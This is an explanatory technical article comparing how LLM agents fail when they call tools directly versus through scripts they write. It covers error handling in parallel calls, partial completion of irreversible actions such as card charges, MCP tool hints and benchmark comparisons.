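# Why AI agents that call tools by writing code fail differently from agents that call tools directly, and how to make them reliable

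## Two ways for an agent to call tools

A tool-using AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by requesting actions from other software, such as searching a database, sending a message or charging a card. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program reads that text and carries out any request in it. Developers commonly arrange this in two ways. With direct tool calling, the model requests each action itself and reads each result before it goes on. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that performs many actions, and reads only what that program returns. The same task can fail in different ways under the two arrangements, and the difference matters most when an action moves money or sends something that nobody can take back.

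### The parts of a tool-using agent

An agent's developer gives the model a list of tools. Each tool has a schema, which consists of a name, a description in ordinary English, and a formal specification of the arguments it accepts, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. *Code Mode*, a September 2025 post by Varda and Pai for the network company Cloudflare, describes how the model calls a tool. The model has learned in training to start a call by emitting a special token with no textual equivalent. It then writes JSON that names the tool and its arguments, and emits another token to mark the end. The harness, the software around the model, then pauses the model, runs the call, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model continue.

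The context window holds everything the model can take into account at one moment: the user's request, the tool schemas, the model's earlier output and every result so far. The window has a maximum size, and developers pay for each token (a word or a piece of one) they put in it.

Many tools reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that provides the schemas for a service's tools, such as those of a billing system, and handles calls to them. Because all MCP servers do this in the same way, an agent can use a server that the agent's developers did not know about.

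Programmatic tool calling also needs a sandbox and stubs. The sandbox is an isolated environment where the model's script runs. It often has no network access of its own, so the script can reach the outside world only through the tools. A stub is a function that the harness generates from a tool's schema so that the script can call the tool like ordinary code. When the script calls a stub, the harness passes the call to the real service. In Cloudflare's design, the harness also adds the access keys, so the script never holds them. According to *Use MCP Gateway with Code Mode*, documentation from ngrok, which sells such a gateway, the harness fetches the tools' input and output schemas from the server, turns them into typed declarations, and can then check the script for type errors before running it.

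The schemas limit what that check can catch. In Varda and Pai's example stubs, the search arguments have names and types, but every result is an object with unspecified contents.

A script can also run in a different place from the shell commands it issues, which is easy to lose track of. *What is Codemode* (Ronacher, 2026) distinguishes the harness, which is trusted software, from the environment where an agent's shell commands run, which may be a different machine with different files. In Pi, the harness it discusses, scripts run on the harness side in their own sandbox, with no network, file system or timers, but any shell commands they issue still run in the agent's shell environment.

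### Twenty invoices by direct calls

Suppose a finance team asks an agent to charge 20 overdue invoices and post a summary to the team's channel. The agent has three tools. `list_overdue_invoices` returns the invoices, `charge_invoice` charges the customer's stored card, and `post_message` writes to the channel. A single charge looks like this:

```json
{"name": "charge_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice_id": "INV-07"}}
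```

The model first requests the list. The harness returns 20 records, all of which enter the context window. If one record includes a note that the customer disputes the bill, the model reads the note before any money moves. It can then skip that invoice or ask the user, even though nobody told it to look for disputes.

Next the model requests the first charge, reads the receipt, requests the second, and so on. If the seventh receipt shows ten times the expected amount, the model can stop before charging the remaining 13 customers. After the twentieth charge, it writes the summary from the receipts in its context and requests the tool call to post it. The job takes 22 tool calls, each requested in a separate pass through the model, plus a 23rd pass to reply to the user.

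Direct calling doesn't have to be this slow, because the model can request all 20 charges in one turn. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* gives the rules for the company's Claude models. The harness may run the calls at the same time or one after another, but it must return all the results together. There must be one result per call, matched to it by an identifier, and each result can carry its own error flag. If the harness skips a call because an earlier one failed, it still returns a result for the skipped call, with a short explanation.

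The job now takes four passes, one each for the list, the charges, the post and the reply. The model can no longer stop between the first charge and the twentieth. It still gets a separate result for each customer, so if only the seventh card is declined, it reads 19 receipts and one error before it writes the summary. A comparison of scripts with direct calls therefore depends a good deal on whether the direct agent made its calls one at a time or in batches.

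### The same invoices by script

With programmatic tool calling, the model can write the whole job at once:

```python
invoices = await list_overdue_invoices()
total = 0
for invoice in invoices:
    receipt = await charge_invoice(invoice["id"])
    total += receipt["amount"]

summary = f"Charged {len(invoices)} overdue invoices, ${total} in all"
await post_message("#billing", summary)
print(summary)
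```

When the model writes this code, its context contains the user's request and the stubs, but no invoices. The code assumes that the first tool returns a plain list, that each invoice has a key named `id`, and that each receipt has one named `amount`.

The model receives nothing while the script runs. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how this works in the company's own service. Each time the code reaches a stub, it pauses while the developer's application receives the request and supplies the result, which goes to the code and not into the model's context. The billing system receives the same 20 charges as before. When the script ends, the model receives the one line the script printed and replies to the user, making two model passes in all.

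So the model can change its plan only before it submits the script or after the script finishes. While the script runs, it follows decisions already written in the code. The script could include a line that skips disputed invoices, but writing that line requires anticipating disputes and knowing how this billing system records them. A free-text note has no effect if the script never reads that field. The script also determines what the model can read afterwards. This one keeps a running total and discards the receipts, so if the total looks wrong, the model has to query the billing system again to find out why.

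Agents can mix the two modes. Ronacher describes a common habit in which the agent looks at five or ten items from a tool's response to learn their form, then writes a script for the rest. In the invoice task, the model could request the list directly and read the records before writing the loop. This takes one more pass but restores the model's chance to notice the dispute. Trying a few items first works less well for the charges, because even a trial charge takes real money.

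### Why developers use scripts

In the invoice task, a script saves little context because the 20 records are short. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example where a script saves much more. A manager asks which of 20 team members went over their travel budget, and each lookup returns 50 to 100 expense items. With direct calls, more than 2,000 items enter the context window, and the model has to add them up by reading them. A script adds them up in code and returns only the names of the two or three people who went over budget.

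Direct calls also make the model copy data from one tool to another. Anthropic's post on code execution with MCP describes an agent that moves a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales record. With direct calls, the model reads the whole transcript and then writes it out again as an argument, and it may make mistakes in copying. A script can pass the transcript in a variable instead. Sensitive data can move between tools the same way without reaching the model.

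Tool definitions also take up space in the context. By Anthropic's count, 58 tools from five servers use about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. Scripts alone don't reduce this, though people often give it as a reason to use them. Varda and Pai's first version, for example, loaded the entire generated interface into the context. An agent saves space when it can look up definitions as it needs them, for instance by opening a file for each tool. Agents that call tools directly can do this too, with a search tool that loads definitions on demand, which Anthropic released on the same day as programmatic tool calling.

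Fewer passes through the model mean less waiting, since each pass takes from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. Here too the fair comparison is with batched direct calls, which already cut the invoice task from 23 passes to four. Calls in the same batch cannot use each other's results, because the model writes them all before it reads any results. A script can pass the result of one call to the next, so it can list the invoices, charge them and post the total without going back to the model in between. The gain disappears when every step needs the model's judgement, and Anthropic's documentation lists such strictly sequential work as a poor fit.

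The remaining reason is training data. Varda and Pai argue that models are better at writing code than at calling tools directly because they have seen code from millions of open-source projects, but have seen tool calls only in examples that the models' developers made up. This is plausible, but developers can change the training data. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models for one tool call at a time. Most did at least as well in Python as in JSON, but the commercial models handled JSON decently, and the paper suggests this may be because their makers had trained them for it.

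### From CodeAct to the current products

The general method comes from that paper, published in February 2024. Earlier researchers had used models to write code that controlled robots or game characters. Wang and colleagues proposed Python as the format for all of an agent's actions and called the method CodeAct. The model writes a piece of code, reads the output or error message, and then writes the next piece. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools, with at most ten turns per task. They reported success rates up to 20 percentage points higher with code than with JSON or formatted text, and up to 30% fewer actions.

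The best model in the test, a version of GPT-4, solved 74% of the tasks with code and about 53% with either alternative. But Claude Instant did worse with code, solving 21% of the tasks compared with 32% with JSON. These models are long out of date. The test also scored only the final answer, so it has little bearing on what a failed script leaves behind.

The idea became a product feature in September 2025, when Cloudflare published Varda and Pai's Code Mode. Code Mode converts the tools of any MCP server into a TypeScript interface and gives the model a single tool that runs TypeScript code. In November 2025, Anthropic published a post on code execution with MCP, then added programmatic tool calling to its developer platform.

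In February 2026 Cloudflare moved the sandbox from the agent's side to the server. Carey's *Code Mode* describes an MCP server for the whole Cloudflare interface, which has over 2,500 endpoints (separate operations that a program can request). The server offers just two tools, `search()` and `execute()`, and both take JavaScript. The agent writes one script to find the endpoints it needs and another to call them. The scripts run on the server, so the agent needs no sandbox of its own. In March Cloudflare extended the approach to its portals, which put several MCP servers behind one address, and turned it on by default (*Code mode for MCP server portals*, 2026). In July Cloudflare (2026) let other software call the search and execute functions directly.

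OpenAI added programmatic tool calling with GPT-5.6, scheduled for release on July 9, 2026 (forum notice *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*), and also supports it in GPT-6 Astra. The model writes scripts in JavaScript, and each script runs in a new runtime with no network access, no general file system and no state from earlier scripts. Anthropic's version runs Python in a container that a developer can reuse across requests, and it works with the company's current models, including the small Haiku 5.5. On both platforms, a tool can only be called directly unless the developer enables it for calls from code. As of July 2026, Google's *Using Tools with Gemini API* listed function calling and code execution as separate tools and described no way for the code to call a developer's own functions.

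The newest example is Code Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Experimental Code Mode to Orchestrate Tool Calls with JavaScript* (2026) reported the feature in November. It is off by default, and Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode* warns that the automatic permission check reviews the script as a whole rather than each tool call.

The providers disagree on whether a job like the invoice run belongs in a script. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls by default for writes and anything that needs approval. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* adds that a tool should stay direct if the model cannot know the form of its result beforehand. On that advice, a script might fetch the invoices and add up the totals, but it would not charge anyone. Anthropic's launch post suggests letting scripts call tools that are safe to retry, and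 a charge is safe to retry only if the billing system recognises the repeat. Yet Anthropic's example for Claude Code edits a file and runs the tests in one script, and Carey has the agent change firewall settings from a script.

Writes inside scripts are therefore already in use. The invoice script shows that using a script removes some failures, adds others and hides others. The script cannot lose its place in the list or add up the receipts wrongly, as a model reading them one by one might. But a misnamed key can stop it at the seventh customer, after the card has been charged. It can also print a total that looks fine despite a problem that the model would have noticed in the records.

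## How a script fails: parallel errors, half-finished work and lost data

An agent that calls tools through a script writes the loops, branches and error handling before it sees any results. If the script doesn't handle an error, Python and JavaScript both stop at that point and never run the rest. A single failed call can therefore end the whole job, whereas an agent calling tools directly would have one bad result to deal with. Much of what goes wrong follows from how the two languages run code, so a reader can deduce it without experiments.

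### One declined card

If each of the 20 charges independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. With 100 charges, it is about 87%. These odds are the same for direct calls. Real failures tend to cluster. An expired access key makes every call fail, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to limit how fast clients call them, a limit that a loop reaches sooner than a model writing out each request. Because of this clustering, a run with no failures is more likely than calculated above, but a run with any failures tends to have more of them.

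The two modes differ in what happens after the failure. Say the bank declines the eighth card. An agent making direct calls one at a time reads the refusal and can go on to the ninth customer. The invoice script has no instruction for a declined card, so it stops. The billing system has charged seven customers, the last twelve invoices are untouched, and neither the post to the channel nor the final `print` has run. The model receives something like this:

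```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "script.py", line 4, in <module>
    receipt = await charge_invoice(invoice["id"])
ToolError: card declined
```

The error message gives the line of code that failed but not the invoice, so it would be the same whether the first card failed or the twentieth. If 2% of charges fail, a run that stops early has already charged about nine customers on average.

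The obvious next step is to fix the script and run it again. The script starts by fetching the overdue invoices, so if the billing system takes paid invoices off that list immediately, the second run deals only with the remaining 13. But if the list is slow to update, or if the model copied the 20 invoice numbers into its code, seven customers pay twice. Only recordings of agents at work can show how often they face this problem.

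A misnamed key also stops the script partway, even when the billing system works correctly. If the field in the receipts is named `amount_paid` and the script uses a different name, the script stops after charging one customer.

### Twenty charges at once

A loop that waits for each charge in turn is slow, and fan-out (sending many independent calls together) is one of the uses for which Anthropic recommends scripts. In Python a common way to do it is `asyncio.gather`:

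```python
receipts = await asyncio.gather(
    *(charge_invoice(invoice["id"]) for invoice in invoices)
)
total = sum(receipt["amount"] for receipt in receipts)
```

All 20 requests go out at about the same time. Suppose the eighth returns an error after half a second, while the others need two seconds. According to *Coroutines and Tasks* in Python's official documentation, `gather` passes the first error to the waiting script immediately, and the other calls keep running. The script never fills in `receipts`, so it has no list of the customers it charged. Any receipts that had arrived before the error would be missing too.

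If the script catches the error and carries on, the 19 open calls continue in the background. The script may then post its summary, or send all the charges again, while the first charges are still going through. If the script doesn't catch the error, it ends, and Python's standard launcher, `asyncio.run`, cancels whatever is still running. Selivanov's *bpo-32314* (2018) added this step to Python.

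Cancelling a task does not stop a request that has already left the sandbox. Python raises a special error inside the task at the next opportunity, which here is while the task waits for the billing system's answer. The billing system still charges the card, but the program is no longer waiting for the receipt. Cancelling does stop a charge that is still queued inside the sandbox. So after a cancellation, some customers may have paid and others not, and the script has no record of which.

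Telling the server about the cancellation may not help either. The Model Context Protocol lets a client cancel a request by sending a notice or, over HTTP, by closing the response stream. Because of network delay, the cancellation can reach the server after the work is complete. The server may ignore it in that case, or if it has no way to cancel the request. The client should ignore any response that arrives after it cancels, even one confirming that a charge went through.

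On Anthropic's platform, a script has even less time to cancel calls. When it is waiting on several tools, the developer's application has to return all the pending results in one message. By the time the code resumes and finds the first error, the application has presumably run all 20 charges.

Python's newer `TaskGroup` cancels the remaining calls as soon as one fails, waits for them to end, and then raises a combined error containing every failure. The Python documentation describes its safety guarantees as stronger than those of `gather`. These guarantees apply to the program's own tasks, none of which keeps running unnoticed. That is useful when the calls are 20 searches, but if they are 20 charges, the script stops waiting for receipts that would have arrived a second and a half later.

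`gather` with `return_exceptions=True` is the better choice for writes. It waits for all 20 calls and returns a list in the original order, with an error object in eighth place and receipts everywhere else. The script still has to check for the error object, because otherwise the line that adds up the amounts in the code above would fail on it, after all the successful charges.

JavaScript offers a similar choice. `Promise.all` fails as soon as one call does. The other calls keep running because JavaScript promises can't be cancelled, but `Promise.all` ignores their results, according to the tutorial site javascript.info. `Promise.allSettled` waits for every call to finish. It returns one object per call, in order, with a status and either the value or the reason for the failure, according to MDN's reference page *Promise.allSettled()*. OpenAI's example script uses `Promise.all`, which is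 reasonable because the script needs both of the figures it reads, a stock level and a demand figure. If a model used the same pattern to make several charges and one failed, it would get an error and no receipts for the charges that succeeded.

| How the calls go out | The other calls after the first error | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `asyncio.gather`, default | Keep running; `asyncio.run` cancels them if the script ends | The first error only |
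| `asyncio.gather` with `return_exceptions=True` | Keep running | All results and errors, in order |
| `asyncio.TaskGroup` | Receive a cancellation | A combined error; finished tasks keep their results if the script saved a reference to them |
| `Promise.all` | Keep running | The first error only |
| `Promise.allSettled` | Keep running | All results and errors, in order |
| Direct calls in one turn | Keep running, or the harness skips them and reports that | One result per call, each with its own error flag |

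Each result of a direct call carries its own error flag, called `isError` in the Model Context Protocol, so the model doesn't have to choose an error-handling construct. A harness developer writes this handling once for all jobs. In a script, the model has to pick the right construct each time, before it knows whether anything will fail. If it picks well, it can learn as much as it would from a batch of direct calls.

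Direct calls and scripts also differ in how well they can use the wording of an error. MCP separates faults in the request, such as an unknown tool name, from errors in carrying it out, and advises clients to show the second kind to the model so that it can correct itself. The specification's example is a rejected travel date, with a message that the date must be in the future and a reminder of today's date. A model can act on that message directly, but an `except` clause can't do much with it unless its author expected that particular problem.

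### Where the data goes

A script's variables are stored in the memory of the process that runs it. OpenAI's single-use runtimes lose them when the script ends, while Anthropic's reusable containers can keep them. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, variables persist into the next request if the developer's application sends back the container's identifier. Without the identifier, the next script starts in a new container and can't access the earlier one's variables or files. Containers expire after 30 days, which affects only jobs with long waits, such as for an approval.

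Keeping the variables after a crash helps the model find out how far the script got. In the sequential script that stopped at the eighth customer, `invoice` still holds the eighth invoice and `total` the sum of seven payments, and the model can check both by running one more line. But `receipt` holds only the seventh receipt, because each pass through the loop overwrote the one before. If the model had put the same code inside a function, as programmers usually do, all three variables would have been lost when the function failed.

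Anthropic also limits each piece of Python submitted this way to 90 seconds, and a script that runs longer returns an error code and a timeout message. In the latest version of the tool, Anthropic gives the model this limit so that it can plan for it. Anthropic also warns that when an agent's scripts and shell commands run on different machines, Claude sometimes acts as if the machines shared files.

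A script can also lose data without crashing. For example, the invoice script might finish and print its total, and the user might then ask for a refund on the twelfth invoice. The refund tool needs a payment reference, which the script discarded with the receipt. The model has to choose what to print before the user asks the next question, and printing everything would put the bulky data that the script was meant to keep out back into the context. OpenAI advises developers to specify exactly what a script must return, including the evidence needed for the final answer, which works for questions they can foresee.

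### Scripts that fail without an error

A script that stops at least produces an error message. Some mistakes let it run to the end and print something plausible. Here is the invoice loop with two additions that look like good practice:

```python
for invoice in invoices:
    try:
        receipt = await charge_invoice(invoice["id"])
        total += receipt.get("amount", 0)
    except Exception:
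        pass

print(f"Charged {len(invoices)} overdue invoices, ${total} in all")
```

The exception handler keeps one declined card from stopping the job, but it also discards the error. The summary counts every invoice on the list, whether or not the charge worked. When the eighth card is declined, the script reports 20 charges but adds up only 19, and the finance team has no reason to doubt the report. A repaired script would count receipts and list the failures by invoice. The default of zero in `receipt.get("amount", 0)` also hides errors. If receipts for foreign customers put the figure in another field, the script would count those payments as zero, and nobody would notice that the total was too low.

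A script can also treat an error message as data. Anthropic's service passes tool results to the code as strings, and its documentation's example of a failed tool is a string that begins with "Error: Query timeout". A sample script in the same documentation fetches a server's log and prints the number of lines that contain "ERROR" in capitals. If the fetch failed with a message like that, the script would print "Found 0 errors". A model that read the message directly would probably not conclude that the server was healthy.

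In Python, calling an asynchronous function without `await` doesn't run it, and the only sign is a warning, according to the Python documentation. If the model leaves out `await` before `post_message`, the channel gets no message, but the script still prints its summary as usual. A script can also lose a call it starts in the background, because Python keeps only a weak reference to the task and may delete it before it finishes unless the script stores its own reference.

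A script can also contain values that the model made up. In the invoice example, the user asked for a summary in "the team's channel", and the script posts to `#billing`. If nobody gave the model that name, it guessed. If the guess is wrong but a channel with that name exists, the summary goes to the wrong place without an error. A model can invent arguments in direct calls too, but there it has usually just read the record it needs. When it writes a script, it hasn't seen the records the code will handle, so it has more values to guess.

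Human programmers make all of these mistakes too, but they normally try their code on test data first, whereas an agent's script often runs for the first time on real customer data.

### What the tool leaves uncertain

More careful code would prevent most of the failures described so far. Others remain however good the code is, because the tool gives no reliable evidence of what happened. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight "anomalies", or ways an agent's actions can leave the outside world in a state that doesn't match the outcome of its task. The paper covers agents in general, but its list fits scripts well.

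It depends on distinguishing what happened in the world from what the agent's software observed. For example, a charge either went through or didn't, but the software may have seen a confirmation, a definite failure, or neither. The paper calls the outcome unknown when the software has seen neither.

Suppose a charge times out, so its outcome is unknown. If the software sends it again and both attempts go through, the customer pays twice (a duplicated effect). If the software assumes success and closes the job, but no money has moved, the payment is missing (a missing committed effect). If it refunds a charge that never went through, the company gives money away. Trofimov and Novikov call this orphaned compensation, where compensation means any action meant to undo an earlier one. They count a blind refund as a violation even when it happens to be right, because the software was guessing.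 A refund tool can avoid guessing by first checking whether the charge exists.

A failure counts as a missing effect only if the software could not have determined whether the action succeeded. If the bank definitely declined the card and the script reported success anyway, like the one with the broad exception handler, that is an ordinary programming error.

With direct calls, the model or the harness decides how to handle an unknown outcome after it occurs, whereas in a script that decision is already in the code. A retry loop risks a duplicate payment, an error handler that continues anyway risks a missing payment, and a clean-up step risks a needless refund. The model can also mishandle an unknown outcome after the script ends. On Anthropic's platform, if the developer's application takes longer than about four minutes to answer a tool call, the code gets a timeout error, and Claude typically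 retries, according to Anthropic's documentation. Repeating the database query in the documentation's example is usually harmless, but a slow payment may already have gone through, so a retry could duplicate it. The result in that example also has a return code of 0, which conventionally means success, despite the timeout.

A failed job can leave uncompensated residue, meaning effects that remain because nothing undid them. In the paper's example, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and, to save time, books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A script that used `gather` would do the same, without any call returning an error. If the agent had booked the flight first, it could have looked for a cheaper hotel before booking one.

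Timing causes two more anomalies. In premature externalization, an action takes effect before the job it belongs to has succeeded. For example, an agent sends an offer letter before the hire is approved, and the approval never comes. A script can do this by posting its summary while charges are still pending. Whether this counts as a fault depends on the standard in use, which may allow an agent to act early if it can undo its actions. In contaminated speculation, a final action depends on something the agent later withdraws. For example, one branch of a job reserves a meeting room and another sends invitations naming it, but then the agent drops the first branch and releases the room. Parallel branches in a script can produce this if an error handler cleans up after one branch without accounting for the others.

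The last two failures involve someone or something outside the job. Conflicting externalization happens when independent runs change the same thing and the result depends on their order, as when two coding agents publish incompatible edits to the same starting version. Two scripts running side by side can cause it just as easily. In a phantom compensation, the agent successfully undoes its action, but somebody has already reacted to it. For example, a supplier starts work on an offer that the agent then withdraws. In the invoice example, a colleague might report the posted total to a manager before the refunds go out.

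### What no script can guarantee

Trofimov and Novikov use the catalogue to derive four limits for tools that provide no information about their effects. They present the limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs for later work, though a related result about timed-out writes has a proof.

The most important limit for the invoice script is that a call can end with its outcome unknown, as the timed-out charge did. The software can then send the call again, assume it succeeded, refund the charge, or abandon the job and leave things as they are. Each choice risks one of the anomalies above. Abandoning the job, for example, leaves residue if the charge did go through. Waiting avoids the choice but never finishes the job. The tool has to provide the solution, which can be a status query, a lasting acknowledgement, or a guarantee that a repeated request returns the original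 outcome. Databases that take part in a joint transaction settle such doubts with a recovery procedure, which ordinary payment and messaging tools don't have.

Another limit is that a script can't generally guarantee that actions across several tools will either all happen or all fail. If it books a non-refundable flight with one company and a non-refundable hotel with another, a crash between the two leaves only one of them booked, and the software has no general way to finish the trip or undo the booking. Preventing this would require the tools to support a preparation step before the final commitment. There is also no general repair when two irreversible actions conflict, so something has to put them in order beforehand. Finally, undoing an action doesn't reverse what outsiders have already done in response to it.

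All four limits apply equally to direct calls and scripts. A script reaches them faster because it can start 20 irreversible actions before the model reads any results.

A harness could be stricter with dangerous tools if it knew which ones they were. MCP lets a server attach four hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Clients must treat these hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. The hints provide no way to check whether a particular call took effect, or to undo it. The hint that repeats are safe doesn't include an idempotency key, the identifier a service uses to recognise a repeated request.

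MCP also has tasks, which go a little further. The server returns a handle, and the client uses it to ask for the final status. Tasks became part of MCP as an experimental feature in November 2025 and moved into an extension in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A handle helps with a slow charge, but if it gets lost on its way to the client, the client doesn't know whether the task exists. Whether to standardise further hints was still an open question for MCP in mid-2026.

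Trofimov and Novikov also counted how servers use the four hints. They queried all 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry as it stood on July 27, 2026, and got tool lists from 4,838 of them, with 98,291 tools in total. About 74% of the tools had at least one hint, but a single publisher inflates that figure because it accounts for 45% of the tools and fills in all four hints on every one. Among the remaining tools, 53% had at least one hint and 30% had all four.

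By default, MCP treats a tool with no hints as one that may make changes, possibly destructive ones, and may be unsafe to call twice. A harness that followed the defaults would have to handle nearly half of those tools as carefully as a card charge, though many of them probably only run searches. The hint about destructive changes is set on 66% of all tools, but it matters only for tools that aren't read-only. Just 13% of all tools have the hint and aren't read-only, and 3% are marked destructive.

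The census covers only what servers declare. The researchers did not call any tools, and they left out servers that run only on the user's machine. A billing service may well recognise repeated charges without declaring this in its annotations, so a developer has to read each tool's description and list of arguments to find out.

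## Benchmarks that compare scripts with direct calls

To find out how often agents' scripts fail, and whether the same agents would do better with direct calls, researchers run the same models both ways on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Three studies from 2026 did this on very different tasks. In one, models only had to pick the right functions and arguments. In another, they answered questions using live servers, and in the third, they wrote and repaired software. Except with a few older models, scripts did about as well as direct calls and often cost less. But hardly any of the tasks involved an action that was hard to undo.

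### Choosing functions and arguments

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 Anthropic and OpenAI models released between November 2024 and July 2026. They used 309 entries from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each entry gives the model a set of functions and a request, such as finding the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. The model passes if it makes every required call with the right arguments. In the direct condition, the model emitted JSON as usual. In the script condition, it wrote a Python script that imported a stub for each function, and the harness ran the script once.

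Scripts matched or beat direct calls for 11 of the 14 models, but the average over all 14 was 77.0% with scripts and 78.6% with direct calls. The average was lower with scripts because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini lost 20 to 27 points, mainly by writing line breaks in a form that Python rejects. Without those three, scripts average 82.3% and direct calls 78.0%, so the lower overall average matters little to a developer who uses a newer model.

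The largest gains from scripts, 10.6 points each for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, also call for caution because both models scored low with direct calls. The three GPT-5.6 models scored between 72% and 76% with direct calls, while the much older GPT-4o scored 82%. Scripts raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 82.8%, about the same as GPT-4o's score with direct calls. The paper doesn't explain why the newer models did worse with direct calls. Something in the test may penalise the way they make such calls, in which case part of the gain has little to do with scripts. Most of the other models' gains are smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is four to five points.

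On requests that needed several independent calls, which scripts are usually expected to handle easily, direct calls averaged 85.5% in the curated categories and scripts 71.4%. Part of that gap comes from the three models with faulty line breaks. In the largest category, 96 requests from real users, scripts led by ten points.

The bigger limitation is that each function is a stub that returns the arguments it received, so a request for the triangle's area returns only the base and the height. No tool returns an error, and no script has to handle an unfamiliar result. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) included unfamiliar results in a later comparison with simulated tools. The harness also stops as soon as the script has run, so a script with a syntax error scores zero and the model can't read the error and try again. The benchmark measures whether a model can express the right calls in code on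 its first attempt. That skill is necessary, but the invoice script in the earlier example contained the right calls and could still stop at the eighth customer.

### Long chains, fan-out and crowded tool lists

Patel and colleagues also ran three smaller tests on tasks where people most often expect scripts to help. Averaged across the 14 models, the results are more mixed than those in the paper's summary.

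| Test | Entries | Direct calls | Scripts | Models in which scripts match or beat direct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 11 |
| Chains of 2 to 20 dependent calls | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 7 |
| Fan-out of 7 to 48 independent calls | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% | 13 |
| Only the relevant tools in context | 31 | 83.6% | 72.6% | 4 |
| 128 tools in context | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% | 6 |

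In a chain, each call needs a value that depends on the call before it. The paper reports that scripts lead by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls, and attributes this to the extra turn that each direct call takes. It gives no breakdown by length to support the figure. Only 10 of the 52 chains have 13 or more calls, and 35 have five or fewer. Across all lengths, scripts score slightly lower than direct calls because of GPT-4.1, which fell from 98.1% with direct calls to 40.4% with scripts. Without GPT-4.1, scripts lead by less than two points.

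Because the stubs only echo their arguments, a script in this test can't pass a result from one call to the next. One task asks for the circumference of a circle with a radius of 7, and then for the perimeter of a square whose side is that long. The model's script calls the circumference function, ignores the output, calculates 2π × 7 itself, and passes that number to the second function. The model therefore has to produce the first result without the tool. This works for geometry, but no model can work out a payment reference before the billing system has issued it. The chains test arithmetic and planning, but they don't test carrying data between tools, which is the main thing a script does in a real chain.

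The gain in speed is clearer. With 13 of the 14 models, scripts completed chains in 32% to 96% of the time that direct calls took. GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long with scripts because it reasoned at length before writing the code. Scripts used about 1.5 times as many input tokens on these tasks, since the prompt had to contain the stubs and the instructions for using them.

Some models scored lower with scripts than with direct calls in the three smaller tests, although the paper's analysis states that all five Anthropic models and the GPT-5.6 models match or exceed their direct scores in all three. On chains, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1%, which is eight more failures out of 52, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 96.2% to 90.4%. With only the relevant tools in context, four of the five Anthropic models did worse with scripts. The samples are small enough that one entry moves a score by two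 or three points, so a single model's drop or gain may be chance.

The case for scripts is strongest for fan-out. The count of 13 models out of 14 overstates it, since ten of them scored 100% both ways. But GPT-5 rose from 71.9% with direct calls to 96.9% with scripts, because it began to omit direct calls when a task needed more than 13. Claude Sonnet 5 omitted none at 48 calls, so the researchers kept raising the number. It made every direct call up to 70, failed a quarter of the tasks at 72, and failed all of them at 100. With scripts it still passed every task at 100, because a loop over a list can't skip calls in this way. Failing a task meant missing at least one direct call, and in ordinary use the model might notice and request the missing calls in its next turn.

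The limit depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 direct calls. Scripts saved tokens only above roughly 26 calls, so the invoice task, with 20 charges, would be slightly too small for a script to save tokens.

In the test with 128 tools, adding irrelevant tools to the context lowered scores for direct calls by 2.3 points on average and raised scores for scripts by 5.5, though scripts scored below direct calls both with and without the added tools. The paper suggests that the fuller context made the correct function easier to identify, but it would be odd if irrelevant tools helped, and over 90% of the total gain came from the same three models that had trouble writing valid scripts. The other 11 models gained about half a point on average, and with 128 tools they did almost equally well with scripts and direct calls. Scripts seem to tolerate a crowded tool list about as well as direct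 calls do, but a test with 31 entries is too small to show much more.

The researchers also tested a third arrangement, in which the agent found its tools by looking through files. Its accuracy dropped by 32 points when the list grew to 128 tools. A model that looks up tool definitions on demand can fail to find the right one.

### Whole tasks on live servers

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about security, but it also compares scripts with direct calls on MCP-Bench, a benchmark built on working MCP servers whose tools return real data. The comparison used 10 of the benchmark's 28 servers, including Wikipedia, Reddit, a weather service, a search engine for academic papers and a unit converter. Twenty tasks used one server, 10 used two and 4 used three. Many of the tasks have conditional branches or need data from one server as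 input for another.

The direct agent worked step by step. The script agent looked for the tools it needed, wrote one program for the whole task, and checked the result. If the program failed or the result looked wrong, the agent could write a new one, up to a limit. The chance to retry makes the experiment much closer to real use than a test that ends after one script. It may also be why GPT-4o did about as well with scripts as with direct calls here, after losing 27 points with scripts in the BFCL test, though the two harnesses differ in other ways.

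Three GPT-4o judges graded how well each agent fulfilled the task, chose its tools and filled in their arguments. The two agents scored about the same in most settings. The script agent typically finished in one turn, while the direct agent often needed dozens. The script agent also used far fewer tokens and less time on average, but more of its runs were very slow, mostly because it spent a long time searching for tools.

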